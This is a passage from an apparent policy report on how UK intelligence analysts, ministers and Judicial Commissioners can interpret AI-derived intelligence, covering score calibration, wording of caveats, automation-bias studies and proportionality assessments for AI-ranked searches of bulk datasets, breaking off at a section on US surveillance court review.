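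Suppliers may not disclose the training mix, but a centre can test calibration without it by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many were real. These figures are invented:

| Score | Alerts | Real attacks | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

This tool ranks alerts well, because alerts with higher scores are more often real attacks, but its scores are badly calibrated and don't match how often the alerts are real. Replacing "0.93" on the screen with "about 30 in 100 alerts like this were real" would fix this.

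The difference affects what the analyst should do. If leaving an intruder alone does 20 times as much harm as locking out an innocent user, she should lock an account whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. She should therefore lock accounts in the top two bands and leave those in the bottom band open while she investigates. If she took the raw scores as the actual chances of an attack, she would lock them all.

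The count needs enough alerts in each score band. If 12 of 40 alerts in a band were real, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. Analysts who can see a high score may also be more inclined to call an alert real, which would make the tool look better calibrated than it is, so people who haven't seen the score should label some of the alerts. The centre should check the new figures against a later month's alerts, and again after every update.

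Verdicts in words need the same test. At the university, analysts closed tickets as malicious in 22 of the 30 cases the agent had labelled "malicious" and in only two of the 40 it had labelled "uncertain". Those analysts had seen the agent's verdicts, so the counts are only a starting point, but a new analyst can learn far more from them than from the word "uncertain".

The evidence that calibrated scores improve triage is indirect. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues described earlier, information about uncertainty helped people reject an automated agent's mistakes. In Rajhans's experiment, showing the confidence display alone produced the fewest correct decisions. An analyst can use a calibrated score to decide how much to check an alert, but she still needs the evidence behind the alert to decide whether someone else has taken over jsmith's account.

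## Giving AI-derived intelligence to senior officials

A minister who doubts an intelligence assessment usually has only the assessment itself, so she cannot check the underlying evidence as an analyst can by opening the logs behind a security alert. Several people have summarised the evidence before it reaches her, and she may not know that an AI system produced some of it.

### From the model to the minister

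In the UK, the intelligence agencies collect material and report on it. All-source analysts then combine those reports with other evidence, such as news stories and diplomats' knowledge, and judge what it all means. The Joint Intelligence Organisation writes all-source assessments for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior policymakers. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of senior representatives from across government, reviews and endorses assessments, most of which the Organisation drafts.

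Suppose that before an election a classifier examines 40,000 social media accounts and flags 500 as fakes run by a single group. Investigators check 100 of the 500 at random and confirm 70. The developers have tested the classifier only on posts in English. In this case, the wording might change as follows.

| Document | Wording | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | The classifier flagged 500 accounts. Of 100 checked at random, 70 were fakes run by the group. All test posts were in English. | |
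| Agency's report | An AI tool with good accuracy found 500 fake accounts. | The error rate and the limits of the data |
| Assessment | It is likely that State X runs a network of 500 fake accounts. | The use of AI |
| Minister's summary | State X is running 500 fake accounts. | The analysts' doubt |

Each writer cut detail because ministers have little time. But the count is now about 150 too high, and the minister has no reason to ask whether the tool works on posts in other languages. The link to State X looks as certain as the count in the summary, but the analysts inferred it from other evidence, since the classifier can't identify who controls the group.

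Caveats disappeared in this way long before AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on Iraqi weapons, which found that several of the Joint Intelligence Committee's key judgements before the war did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. AI adds technical caveats that analysts may not fully understand.

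Hughes and colleagues suggest simplifying those caveats in stages. Analysts start with several measures, such as error rates at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. They reduce these to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence", which helps them choose the wording of the assessment.

A single rating is easy to read, but it doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. Two systems that detect fake accounts could both be rated "moderate" even if 30 of every 100 accounts flagged by the first are genuine and the second misses 60 of every 100 fakes. A minister should hesitate to name accounts publicly based only on the first system's flags. If the second system finds nothing, she shouldn't tell voters on that basis that the election is free of interference.

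### What senior officials made of AI-derived intelligence

GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues from CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion of a simulated crisis, with 16 senior officials. The officials had to respond to a threat to an election using made-up outputs from an imaginary but plausible classifier. (The study did not cover the use of AI in warrant applications.)

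The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. They trusted the output more when it agreed with other sources that people could interpret. They also scrutinised it much more closely than they usually would other intelligence.

The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the model. Those who knew most led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

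Sixteen people in one scenario are too few to show how common these reactions are. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious. The exercise had no comparison group given the same intelligence from another source, so it can't show whether the extra scrutiny improved the officials' decisions.

The distinction between events and causes is still sensible. Investigators can check a sample of the accounts a classifier flags, but the classifier was not built to determine who is paying for those accounts or why.

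Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- guidance on how to word AI-related caveats, and on when to tell readers that AI contributed;
- assessments that non-specialists can understand, with technical detail on request;
- a review of the training that analysts need;
- basic briefings on AI for decision-makers and their staff;
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings;
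- formal accreditation of AI systems, with each organisation testing whether a system suits a particular problem.

They expected that as officials became more comfortable with AI, officials would need less assurance, until the expert briefings might be unnecessary. This seems the weakest part of their advice, because being comfortable with one system does not protect officials when a new model fails in new ways.

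The first recommendation is the easiest to check from outside. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for more than 1,700 government analysts, was supposed to develop the guidance. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) came out on the same day, eleven months after the CETaS report, and neither mentions AI. Agencies may have adopted some of the recommendations in internal guidance or training, which these documents would not necessarily show. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that was not peer reviewed, reports that most intelligence analysts receive little training in what AI outputs represent.

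### Writing the briefing

The UK already has a fixed scale for words of probability, the PHIA Probability Yardstick:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

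The UK government prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. That reason doesn't apply to a measured error rate, so a briefing can express the analysts' judgement in words and give the error rate as a number.

Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. Confidence is different from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it might both say it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but the first can say so with high confidence and the second only with low confidence. A paper from the US National Intelligence University reports that confidence levels confuse both analysts and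 their readers, partly because the same factors affect confidence and probability.

An AI system's score is a third thing, and analysts shouldn't translate it directly into a word from the Yardstick. Suppose the flagged accounts in the election case have an average score of 0.93. A hurried analyst might write:

> AI analysis shows with 93 per cent confidence that State X is using 500 fake accounts to swing the election.

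The 0.93 is about whether each account is a fake, and the sample suggests that it is too high even for that. It has nothing to do with State X. The figure of 500 includes the false positives, and "swing" claims an effect that nobody has measured. A better version would be:

> It is likely (55 to 75 per cent) that State X directs a network of fake accounts posting about the election. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. An AI system flagged 500 accounts. Investigators checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed that 70 were fake, so we estimate 300 to 390 of the 500 are fake. The system may have missed others, and nobody has tested it on posts in languages other than English. Payment records, which the system did not use, link 12 of the confirmed accounts to a company that works for State X. We do not know whether the posts have changed any votes. If we learned that the company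 ran the accounts for a different client, we would change our judgement to "unlikely".

This briefing is much longer, but a minister in a hurry can stop after two sentences. It makes clear that only the payment records support the link to State X. The last sentence follows the UK government's standards, under which analysts should identify, where appropriate, what would change how uncertain they are. Under the same standards, analysts should also separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions.

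The parts of a judgement can each be likely when the whole is not. If the analysts put the chance that State X directs the network at 65 per cent, the chance that any one flagged account belongs to a network run by State X is

0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, or about 46 per cent.

On the Yardstick, that is only a "realistic possibility". The assessment could justify a general warning about State X, but it would be weak grounds for publicly linking a particular account to that government.

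A briefing should also give the date of the test. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data diverged from their training data.

Deciding whether to mention AI at all is harder. Many of the people CETaS consulted thought most final assessments needed to say only that analysts had used it. Describing a tool in detail can lead officials to give it too much weight. Mentioning AI might also make them dismiss good intelligence, since the officials in the exercise judged AI-derived intelligence much more harshly. But a minister can't ask how often the classifier is wrong without knowing that one produced the count.

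A reasonable rule is to mention AI whenever the judgement would change if the AI's output were wrong. Software that translated one of fifty corroborating reports would not need a mention, while the classifier in the election case would. Under the UK standards, analysts should record the methods they used, but they can choose whether to mention them in the assessment.

### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

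Officials vary so much in technical knowledge that a short course looks like the obvious remedy. The best-known evidence against it comes from Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which a journal published in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK. (The Russian and Chinese samples covered only people in cities.)

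Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. Each participant completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten actual rounds.

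The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent for those at the top.

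Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate how much they know. Someone with no experience of AI has little reason to trust it. Someone who has seen it work a few times may trust it too much, while an expert has also seen it fail.

The data support only part of this. The experiment measured how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants were right in only about 53 per cent of practice rounds, so many had good reason to consider a second opinion.

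The fall at the top of the scale is also less certain than it looks. If *x* is a person's background score, the model is

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²,

leaving out terms such as age and the difficulty of the task. This peaks when *x* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But the simple averages peaked at around 0.2, so an agency can't tell from this study how much knowledge is the risky amount. The figure of 16 per cent corresponds to a score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9 the same formula gives about 19 per cent, nearly the same as for people with no background at all. There were also few real experts in the sample, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

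Another of the study's results supports teaching people more about AI. Participants who had done badly in the practice rounds made some changes that corrected a mistake and others that introduced one. The share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as participants' background in AI increased.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

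Cadets scored higher on AI background, but that did not explain the difference. AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for being a cadet, practice scores and other factors. The analysis looked for a straight-line effect and could have missed a peak in the middle, so it is not a clean test of the Dunning–Kruger explanation. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its cadets, and they took the survey three years after the public did.

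The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust, but this figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. But they counted 1,592 rounds, and 702 people with five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice would have received advice in only about 1,560. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person and there was nothing to reject.

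The cadets paid attention to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for people who write caveats, but the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate in this experiment, and readers who take statements about testing seriously are easily misled by false ones.

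Together, the two studies suggest that a little knowledge may make people more willing to follow AI. They don't show that a little knowledge leads to worse decisions than none, but they are a reason to test how a course affects officials' judgement before relying on it.

### Preparing the officials

CREST's guide for senior managers gives them five questions to ask. In short, they are:

- How would the explanation of the output change if the inputs changed?
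- How will the system change the processes I am accountable for?
- How can we challenge both the output and our interpretation of it?
- How do we make proper use of our analysts' expertise?
- How do we make sure that everyone affected understands their part in the process?

The third question is the most useful for a minister. CREST warns that when a system gives no explanation, people fill the gap with their own beliefs and hunches. In the election case, an official who already suspects State X may read the 500 flags as proof of its involvement. The other questions better suit the head of an assessment body, who, unlike a minister with ten minutes to read a paper, can change the process. The guide reports no test of whether asking these questions improves decisions.

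The evidence on training officials is also indirect. A short course can teach the difference between a score and a probability, and is cheap enough to offer to the staff who prepare a minister's papers. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from education, but cadets spend years at the academy, while a minister might spend an hour on a course. In cyber defence, studies described earlier found that teaching people about the risks of AI did not remove automation bias.

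The evidence for exercises with planted errors is somewhat better, because they give participants feedback, and feedback tended to go with better results in the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined. However, none of the participants in those experiments were ministers, and officials in the CETaS exercise were observed but not trained.

In an hour, officials could review ten short briefings, four of which contain an error. One might present a score as a probability, and another might count the same source twice. Officials would decide whether each briefing supports a proposed action and learn immediately whether they were right. The organisers should also count how many of the six sound briefings the officials reject, since those in the CETaS exercise were already wary of AI.

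A technical adviser in the room is the most practical help with a particular decision. Participants in the CETaS exercise considered an adviser essential, and one official would not have made a policy decision without first talking to an expert. These views don't establish whether an adviser improves decisions. Access to experts also doesn't guarantee understanding. Hughes and colleagues note evidence to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, struggled with key terms and statistics despite having scientific advisers throughout the pandemic.

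Having an adviser can also make it easier for everyone else to stay silent, as the better-informed officials did in the exercise. As a precaution, the adviser can ask the decision-maker to restate the judgement before acting on it. If the minister in the election case says that the AI is 93 per cent sure about State X, the adviser still has time to correct her.

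## Asking a judge to approve an AI tool

After a minister signs a warrant, a Judicial Commissioner reviews the decision from a file, usually without a technical adviser. She approves the use of a power, such as intercepting messages or examining a large dataset, and does not certify software. An AI tool appears in the file either as part of the evidence against someone or as the agency's method of searching data it holds. When the agency searches with the tool, the tool's errors affect whose records analysts read, so she can't assess the intrusion without knowing something about how the tool behaves.

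### Necessity and proportionality

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it for reasons such as national security, but only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, a report for CETaS, set out four questions that UK courts use to decide this. They come from a 2013 Supreme Court case, Bank Mellat v HM Treasury:

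- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
- Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
- Could a less intrusive measure achieve it?
- Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

A tool's behaviour affects the last three. If the people it ranks highly are no more likely to be hostile than anyone else, reading their records has no rational connection to the aim. If a narrower search would find the same people, the agency has a less intrusive measure available. The balance depends partly on how many uninvolved people are exposed and what happens to them afterwards.

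The lawyers and officials whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed sometimes used "necessity" for the first question and sometimes for the third. This matters because an applicant can describe a grave threat at length and call the warrant necessary without ever mentioning the alternatives.

Two people can answer these questions differently, but going through them in order shows where they disagree. Lord Reed and Lord Sumption disagreed about the last two questions in Bank Mellat itself. Janjeva and colleagues also cite a study in which legal experts' existing policy preferences appeared to affect whether they judged an action proportionate.

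### A ranking of 200,000 people

Suppose an agency holds travel and payment records on 200,000 people and believes about 20 of them carry money for a hostile state. This is a bulk personal dataset, a collection in which most people are of no intelligence interest, and the agency needs a warrant to examine it. The agency proposes using a model to rank everyone in it by how closely their records resemble those of known couriers. Analysts would then open the full records of the top 200.

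The agency has tested the model on an older dataset of the same size, in which it already knew who the 20 couriers were.

| | First 100 | Next 100 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers found | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Other people exposed | 90 | 96 | 186 |
| Others exposed per courier found | 9 | 24 | 13 |
| Couriers still missed | 10 | 6 | 6 |

A judge can learn a lot from this table without knowing the model's mathematics. If analysts opened 200 records at random, they would find 0.02 couriers on average. With the ranking, they find about 700 times as many, so it is clearly connected to the aim. The agency could also call the model more than 99.9 per cent accurate, but that is true whether analysts stop at 100 records or 200, so the figure doesn't help anyone choose between them.

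The choice depends on what the next hundred records add. They expose 24 uninvolved people for each courier found, compared with nine in the first hundred. The average across both hundreds is 13. A minister who would accept 15 uninvolved people per courier but not 20 might sign an application that gave only the average, but reject the same search if she saw the figure for the next hundred separately.

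Whether finding four more couriers justifies opening 96 more people's records also depends on what the money is for. Janjeva and colleagues say that more collateral intrusion (intrusion on people of no intelligence interest) is acceptable when lives are at risk. They also cite earlier CETaS research in which intelligence analysts generally regarded a miss as the most serious error. Analysts who draft an application may therefore prefer the longer list, and the judge may be the first person to ask about the shorter one.

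The judge should also ask about other methods. Suppose a simple rule flags everyone who paid cash for three flights to the same city, and nine of the 60 people it flags are couriers. The rule exposes 51 uninvolved people. The model's top 100 includes ten couriers and exposes 90 uninvolved people. The agency would have to explain why finding one more courier justifies opening the records of 39 more uninvolved people.

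The figures are less certain than they look, because the test included only 20 couriers. A model that found 14 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. Nobody opens the records of people ranked below 200th, so the agency also can't count the couriers the model misses in live use, and the figure of six missed couriers is a prediction from old data.

The judge reviews the minister's decision on the principles of judicial review, so she cannot choose the cut-off herself. She can ask whether the minister knew that half the list would include ten of the 14 couriers, and why he rejected the shorter list.

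### Six factors to consider

Janjeva and colleagues designed a framework to bring out facts like these. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they held interviews and focus groups with 14 people from government agencies and law enforcement, along with lawyers outside government. Participants considered three fictitious scenarios in which they had to judge necessity and proportionality. The framework also draws on case law and on earlier work by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel. It groups its questions under six factors:

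- **datasets**: which records the agency uses to train, test and run the tool, how sensitive they are, and whether it could use fewer;
- **results**: how accurate and explainable they are, who sees them, and whether anyone will act on them alone;
- **human inspection**: when a person looks at the results, and whether there are enough people to do it;
- **tool design**: what biases it has, who controls its thresholds, and when it needs retraining;
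- **data management**: who has access, and when the agency deletes the data;
- **timelines and resources**: how urgent and serious the threat is, and whether the tool can produce results in time.

Timing matters in a privacy assessment because a less intrusive method isn't a real alternative if it produces results too late.

The framework covers the analysis of data that an agency has already collected. It is meant to supplement the legal test, and the paper recommends that agencies try it and assess whether it helps. The fourteen interviewees are too few to represent everyone who writes or reviews applications, as the paper acknowledges. But they rarely or never mentioned how intrusion grows with the number of people affected, or whether a tool was still a prototype. That makes a good case for a checklist, because an application written without prompts could easily leave these out.

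An agency can also use a checklist to defend a decision it has already made. Janjeva and colleagues cite De Londras and Tregidga, who studied European counter-terrorism law and warned that assessments made in advance may reinforce the assumptions behind a policy. An agency that has spent two years building a model has a strong incentive to answer in the model's favour. In the courier case, a judge should be more impressed if the agency reports the cash rule's nine couriers than if it says it considered alternatives and found none suitable.

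### The panel's assessment aid

IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel rearranged and extended these questions in its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) so that they follow a model from first idea to final use. Calder chairs the panel and co-wrote the CETaS report, so the aid does not independently confirm that the framework works.

The aid is meant to help people check that an AI model is the right tool for a task. It is not the legal test of proportionality under the Investigatory Powers Act or a statement of IPCO policy, so an agency could answer every question well and still fail to get its warrant. The panel says there are no right or wrong answers, but some are far more useful to a judge than others.

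At the **concept** stage, the panel asks why AI suits the task better than fixed rules and why the past should be a good guide to the future. The agency can answer well by comparing both methods on the same records and explaining how couriers might change their habits to avoid detection. The panel also asks about the effects of false positives and false negatives, and whether the tool is appropriate for urgent cases, less urgent ones or both. The agency should name the person who can change the settings. If any analyst can extend the list from 200 to 500, the agency could run a different search from the one the judge approved.

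Another question at this stage is whether more intrusion during training could reduce intrusion when the tool is used. Suppose that training the model on 5,000 more people's records would let it find the same 14 couriers in a list of 120 people instead of 200. Each search would then expose 80 fewer people. If every record counted as an equal intrusion, it would take 63 searches to offset the extra training data. It would take far fewer if software processing a record were much less intrusive than an analyst reading it. Janjeva and colleagues recommend measuring whether such promised reductions happen.

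During **development**, the agency trains and tests the model. The panel expects much of the relevant information to be in the warrant papers and the model card, a document in which developers describe a model and its limits. A good answer includes where the records came from, who labelled people as couriers and on what evidence. If police caught all the known couriers at airports, the test is poor evidence of how well the model identifies couriers who travel by train.

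The agency should also tell the judge how many known couriers were in the test and whether the errors fall mainly on one group. If 150 of the 186 uninvolved people share a nationality, the judge needs to know that and whether the purpose of the search explains it. If an outside company supplied the model, the agency should say what it knows about the company's data and whether the agency's data could leak to the company.

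**Operation** covers whether the model suits the particular job, since a well-tested model can still be wrong for it. The panel asks whether the new data match the data used in training and testing, whether people can understand the results, and whether they can feasibly check them. At an hour per record, one analyst needs five weeks to check 200 records. If the couriers will move the money in three days, the agency needs more analysts or a shorter list.

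The panel also asks whether the agency can stop partway. In the courier case, a good answer would be that analysts open the first 100 records, report what they found, and continue only if a senior officer agrees that opening the next 100 is justified.

**Exploitation** is the use of the results. A good answer covers who will see the 200 names, what training they have had in the tool's limits, when the agency will delete its notes on the 186, and what happens if an analyst wrongly reports someone as a courier.

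The panel pays particular attention to model chains, in which one model's results go into another without a person checking them. If the agency automatically retrained its model on the 14 couriers it found, the model would get better at finding people like them, but not people like the six it missed. If the list fed a system that selects whose data to collect next, a false positive could lead to further surveillance of an innocent person. The agency should explain where in the chain a person makes a decision.

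The aid has 26 questions across the four stages, followed by nine for an overall evaluation. That is too many to answer from scratch for every warrant application. An agency could answer most of the concept and development questions once for each version of a tool and attach those answers to every application. The rest of the application could then deal mostly with the particular search. Neither the aid nor the CETaS report includes evidence that these questions improve a judge's decisions.

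### Is a machine's search an intrusion?

In the courier case, software processes 200,000 people's records, and analysts read the records of 200 of those people. People disagree about whether the processing intrudes on the privacy of the other 199,800.

One government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that machine selection does invade privacy, but thought it important that nothing reaches "human consciousness" at first. This argument has some merit, because a program that scores a travel record does not recognise a neighbour's name or tell anyone where he went. Janjeva and colleagues also quote earlier research that takes the opposing view, that collecting, storing and processing the data is intrusive whether a person or an algorithm does it. A law enforcement lawyer took a position in between, and would not let a computer do anything a human wasn't allowed to do, but thought a computer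 might be less intrusive when doing something permitted.

In Bridges, a 2020 case about police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal partly supported the first view. It called the effect on each person in Mr Bridges's position negligible and declined to multiply it by the number of people affected. Critics reply that such systems put whole populations under surveillance, even if each person barely notices. Parliament has also given bulk personal datasets their own safeguards, which is hard to explain if the number of uninvolved people doesn't matter.

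A judge may not always need to decide how intrusive machine processing is. The cash rule and the model both process all 200,000 records, so machine processing gives her no reason to prefer either. But suppose the agency could instead trace the contacts of three known couriers. This would involve only 400 people, but analysts would read all of their records. A judge who thinks machine processing is a negligible intrusion should prefer the model, which exposes fewer people to human readers. One who thinks it is a substantial intrusion on everyone in the dataset might prefer tracing contacts.

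Machine processing seems to be at least some intrusion on privacy. At an hour per record, one analyst would need about a century of working time to read 200,000 records, so the search is possible only because software does most of it. Language models also weaken the distinction between a machine processing messages and a person reading them. If a model reads a thousand messages and summarises the state of someone's marriage, the analyst learns about the marriage without opening any of them.

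Janjeva and colleagues recommended regular surveys of how intrusive the public finds automated analysis, and CETaS surveyed public attitudes in 2025. A judge can use such surveys to learn what people expect, which is part of assessing privacy. But she can't use them to decide how much weight to give an intrusion on a particular person, especially one who will never learn about it.

### Why intrusion has no single number

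Calder told Computer Weekly that, as a mathematician and computer scientist, she once thought it was possible to start quantifying intrusion from the amount and nature of the data and the length of time it covered. In November 2018 the panel held a conference on privacy metrics with academics and campaign groups. She now doubts that there will ever be "metrics of intrusion in a quantified sense", because too much depends on context.

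The *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022), by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, lists factors such as urgency, sensitivity and marginal benefit. It stars those that usually carry more weight but doesn't combine the factors into a score.

Scoring intrusion is difficult partly because it means weighing different kinds of data against each other. If an electoral register entry gets one point and a medical record gets ten, reading 200 register entries scores the same as reading 20 medical records, but no measurement could show whether the two are equally intrusive. The counts in the courier case avoid this problem because they compare the same kind of record, opened by the same analysts for the same purpose. In that comparison, exposing 90 people is less intrusive than exposing 186. The counts are much less helpful for comparing the model with contact tracing, because the two methods intrude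 in different ways.

Some CETaS interviewees feared that a formula would create false confidence, especially in borderline cases. An outside lawyer thought percentages might help explain an issue to Judicial Commissioners, but doubted they could reflect the circumstances of each case. These views are compatible if numbers describe parts of the intrusion and the judge still weighs the intrusion as a whole.

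Intrusion can also build up across warrant applications that each look reasonable. If 30 teams ran a search like this one and each exposed a different 186 people, they would expose 5,580 people in total. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that agencies count their automated systems, track how much data those systems process, and map how they feed into each other. Without these records, a judge who reviews one warrant at a time can't see the total.

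### The help available to a judge

The panel's advice to Judicial Commissioners can be written or spoken. IPCO says much of it is too sensitive to publish, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner decides what to release. The panel has advised on software that recognises people by their voices. Members also accompany inspectors, and Calder says they help the inspectors phrase a technical question or understand the answer. A judge could use the same help before sending a question to an agency.

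In May 2023 the panel began work on a three-level AI training programme for Judicial Commissioners and other IPCO staff. The training should help a judge recognise what is missing from a file, and an invented application such as the courier case could test whether it does.

A judge can get help most directly by requesting clarification. The 93 requests in 2024 went to people outside IPCO, so that total would leave out questions that the panel or IPCO's own lawyers answered. Neither the total nor the 13 refusals that year measures how often judges questioned an AI tool.

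Judicial Commissioners may have less time to consider each application. IPCO reported that warrant applications stayed fairly level between 2022 and 2024, but that it had recently reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work. Its budget for 2025/26 was about 4 per cent lower than the year before. It also listed public authorities' growing use of AI as one of its new challenges.

Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, told Computer Weekly that there was a case for more openness about the panel's advice and how judges respond to it. He suggested that panel members could appear before Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in private where necessary. Calder said that no one had ignored the panel's advice during her time on it, but outsiders can't check this while most of the advice is secret.

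### Relying on the agency's own account

Everything the judge knows about the courier model comes from the agency that wants to use it. If the agency leaves out the cash rule or overstates the test results, even a well-trained judge won't necessarily notice. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* argues that intelligence agencies use advanced AI processing almost entirely in secret. The campaign group's own account of what the agencies do relies heavily on words such as "likely", which shows how little outsiders can establish.

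Two failures at MI5 show what can go wrong, although neither was about AI. The first was MI5's unlawful handling of personal data, described at the start of this report. MI5's internal documents compared the problem areas to the "Wild West". With the panel's help, IPCO identified serious deficiencies in November 2018, and its inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 the following year.

That case matters for AI applications because promises about data handling are part of the argument for proportionality. Practitioners told Janjeva and colleagues that a strong retention policy should reassure overseers, and one said that an agency with appropriate protections should get "a degree of latitude". In the courier case, the promise to delete the notes on 186 uninvolved people makes the search easier to approve, but it protects those people only if someone deletes the notes. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal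 also criticised the practice of describing unlawful data failures as a "high legal risk", which could suggest that the law might have been broken when it already had been.

The other case concerned Agent X, an MI5 informant whose former partner accused him of abuse. When speaking to a BBC journalist, an MI5 officer departed from the policy of neither confirming nor denying who is an agent. MI5 later gave the High Court and the Tribunal false evidence that it had kept to the policy. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises the findings of the Deputy Commissioner, Sir John Goldring, who found that the officer knew throughout what he had done and did not report it. He also found that others at MI5 knew, and that the agent's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry.

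MI5 twice gave IPCO the same false assurance. Goldring found that lawyers had not explained the duty of candour to the people whose accounts went into MI5's witness statements. Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, said that failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight". LBC's *MI5 under scrutiny after report finds 'serious failings'* reported that MI5's director general had apologised for the false evidence and for being slow to recognise what had happened. He has set up a programme of changes, which IPCO will monitor.

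An agency can also mislead a judge without knowing it. In October 2026, GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other storage devices, some of which may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. Martin (2026) reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that, in Leveson's view, GCHQ still did not understand the scale of the losses clearly enough, so even an honest answer from GCHQ about where all its data were would have been incomplete.

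Calder defends the present arrangement by arguing that close working relationships bring access. Agencies brief the panel on technology they use and may use in future, and members have attended AI workshops at GCHQ. Members can therefore raise a problem while engineers are still designing a tool, long before a judge sees a file. Calder thinks a more formal system would be "bureaucratic and formulaic". Panel members also took part in the inspections that examined MI5's data failures, so working closely with an agency did not stop them from scrutinising it.

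She is probably right that engineers will say more in a workshop than in reply to a legal demand, but good relations don't guarantee access. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024. Inspectors who have access can also fail to verify what they are told. IPCO's 2022 inspection found significant failings in how MI5 had handled Agent X, but IPCO still accepted a false assurance about what an officer had told a journalist.

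AI tools have an advantage here, because it is easier to repeat a test than to reconstruct a private conversation. A panel member could choose old cases that the developers had never seen, run the courier model on them and count how many couriers appeared in the top 100 and the top 200. According to Computer Weekly, IPCO contracts each panel member for 20 days a year. That is too little time to check thousands of warrants, but one test could serve every application that used the same version of the tool on similar data. Until someone outside the agency has run such a test, a judge should treat the figures in the file as the agency's claims.

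## How courts have reviewed systems they could not inspect

A Judicial Commissioner who approves a search in advance has to rely on what the agency tells her. Courts that review a system already in use have more time and sometimes hear from an opposing party, but they have also had to rule on software that no judge had examined.

### An alert list that nobody described correctly

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), dated 2 March and originally top secret, records that judges approved a surveillance programme for more than two years based on a false description of it. The court hears US government applications for national security surveillance, usually in secret and with no opposing party. From May 2006, it let the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, collect phone call records in bulk, although nearly all of them concerned people the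 FBI was not investigating.

The judges would ordinarily have refused such an application. They approved this one partly because the government promised that analysts would search the records only with phone numbers for which facts supported a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to the groups under investigation.

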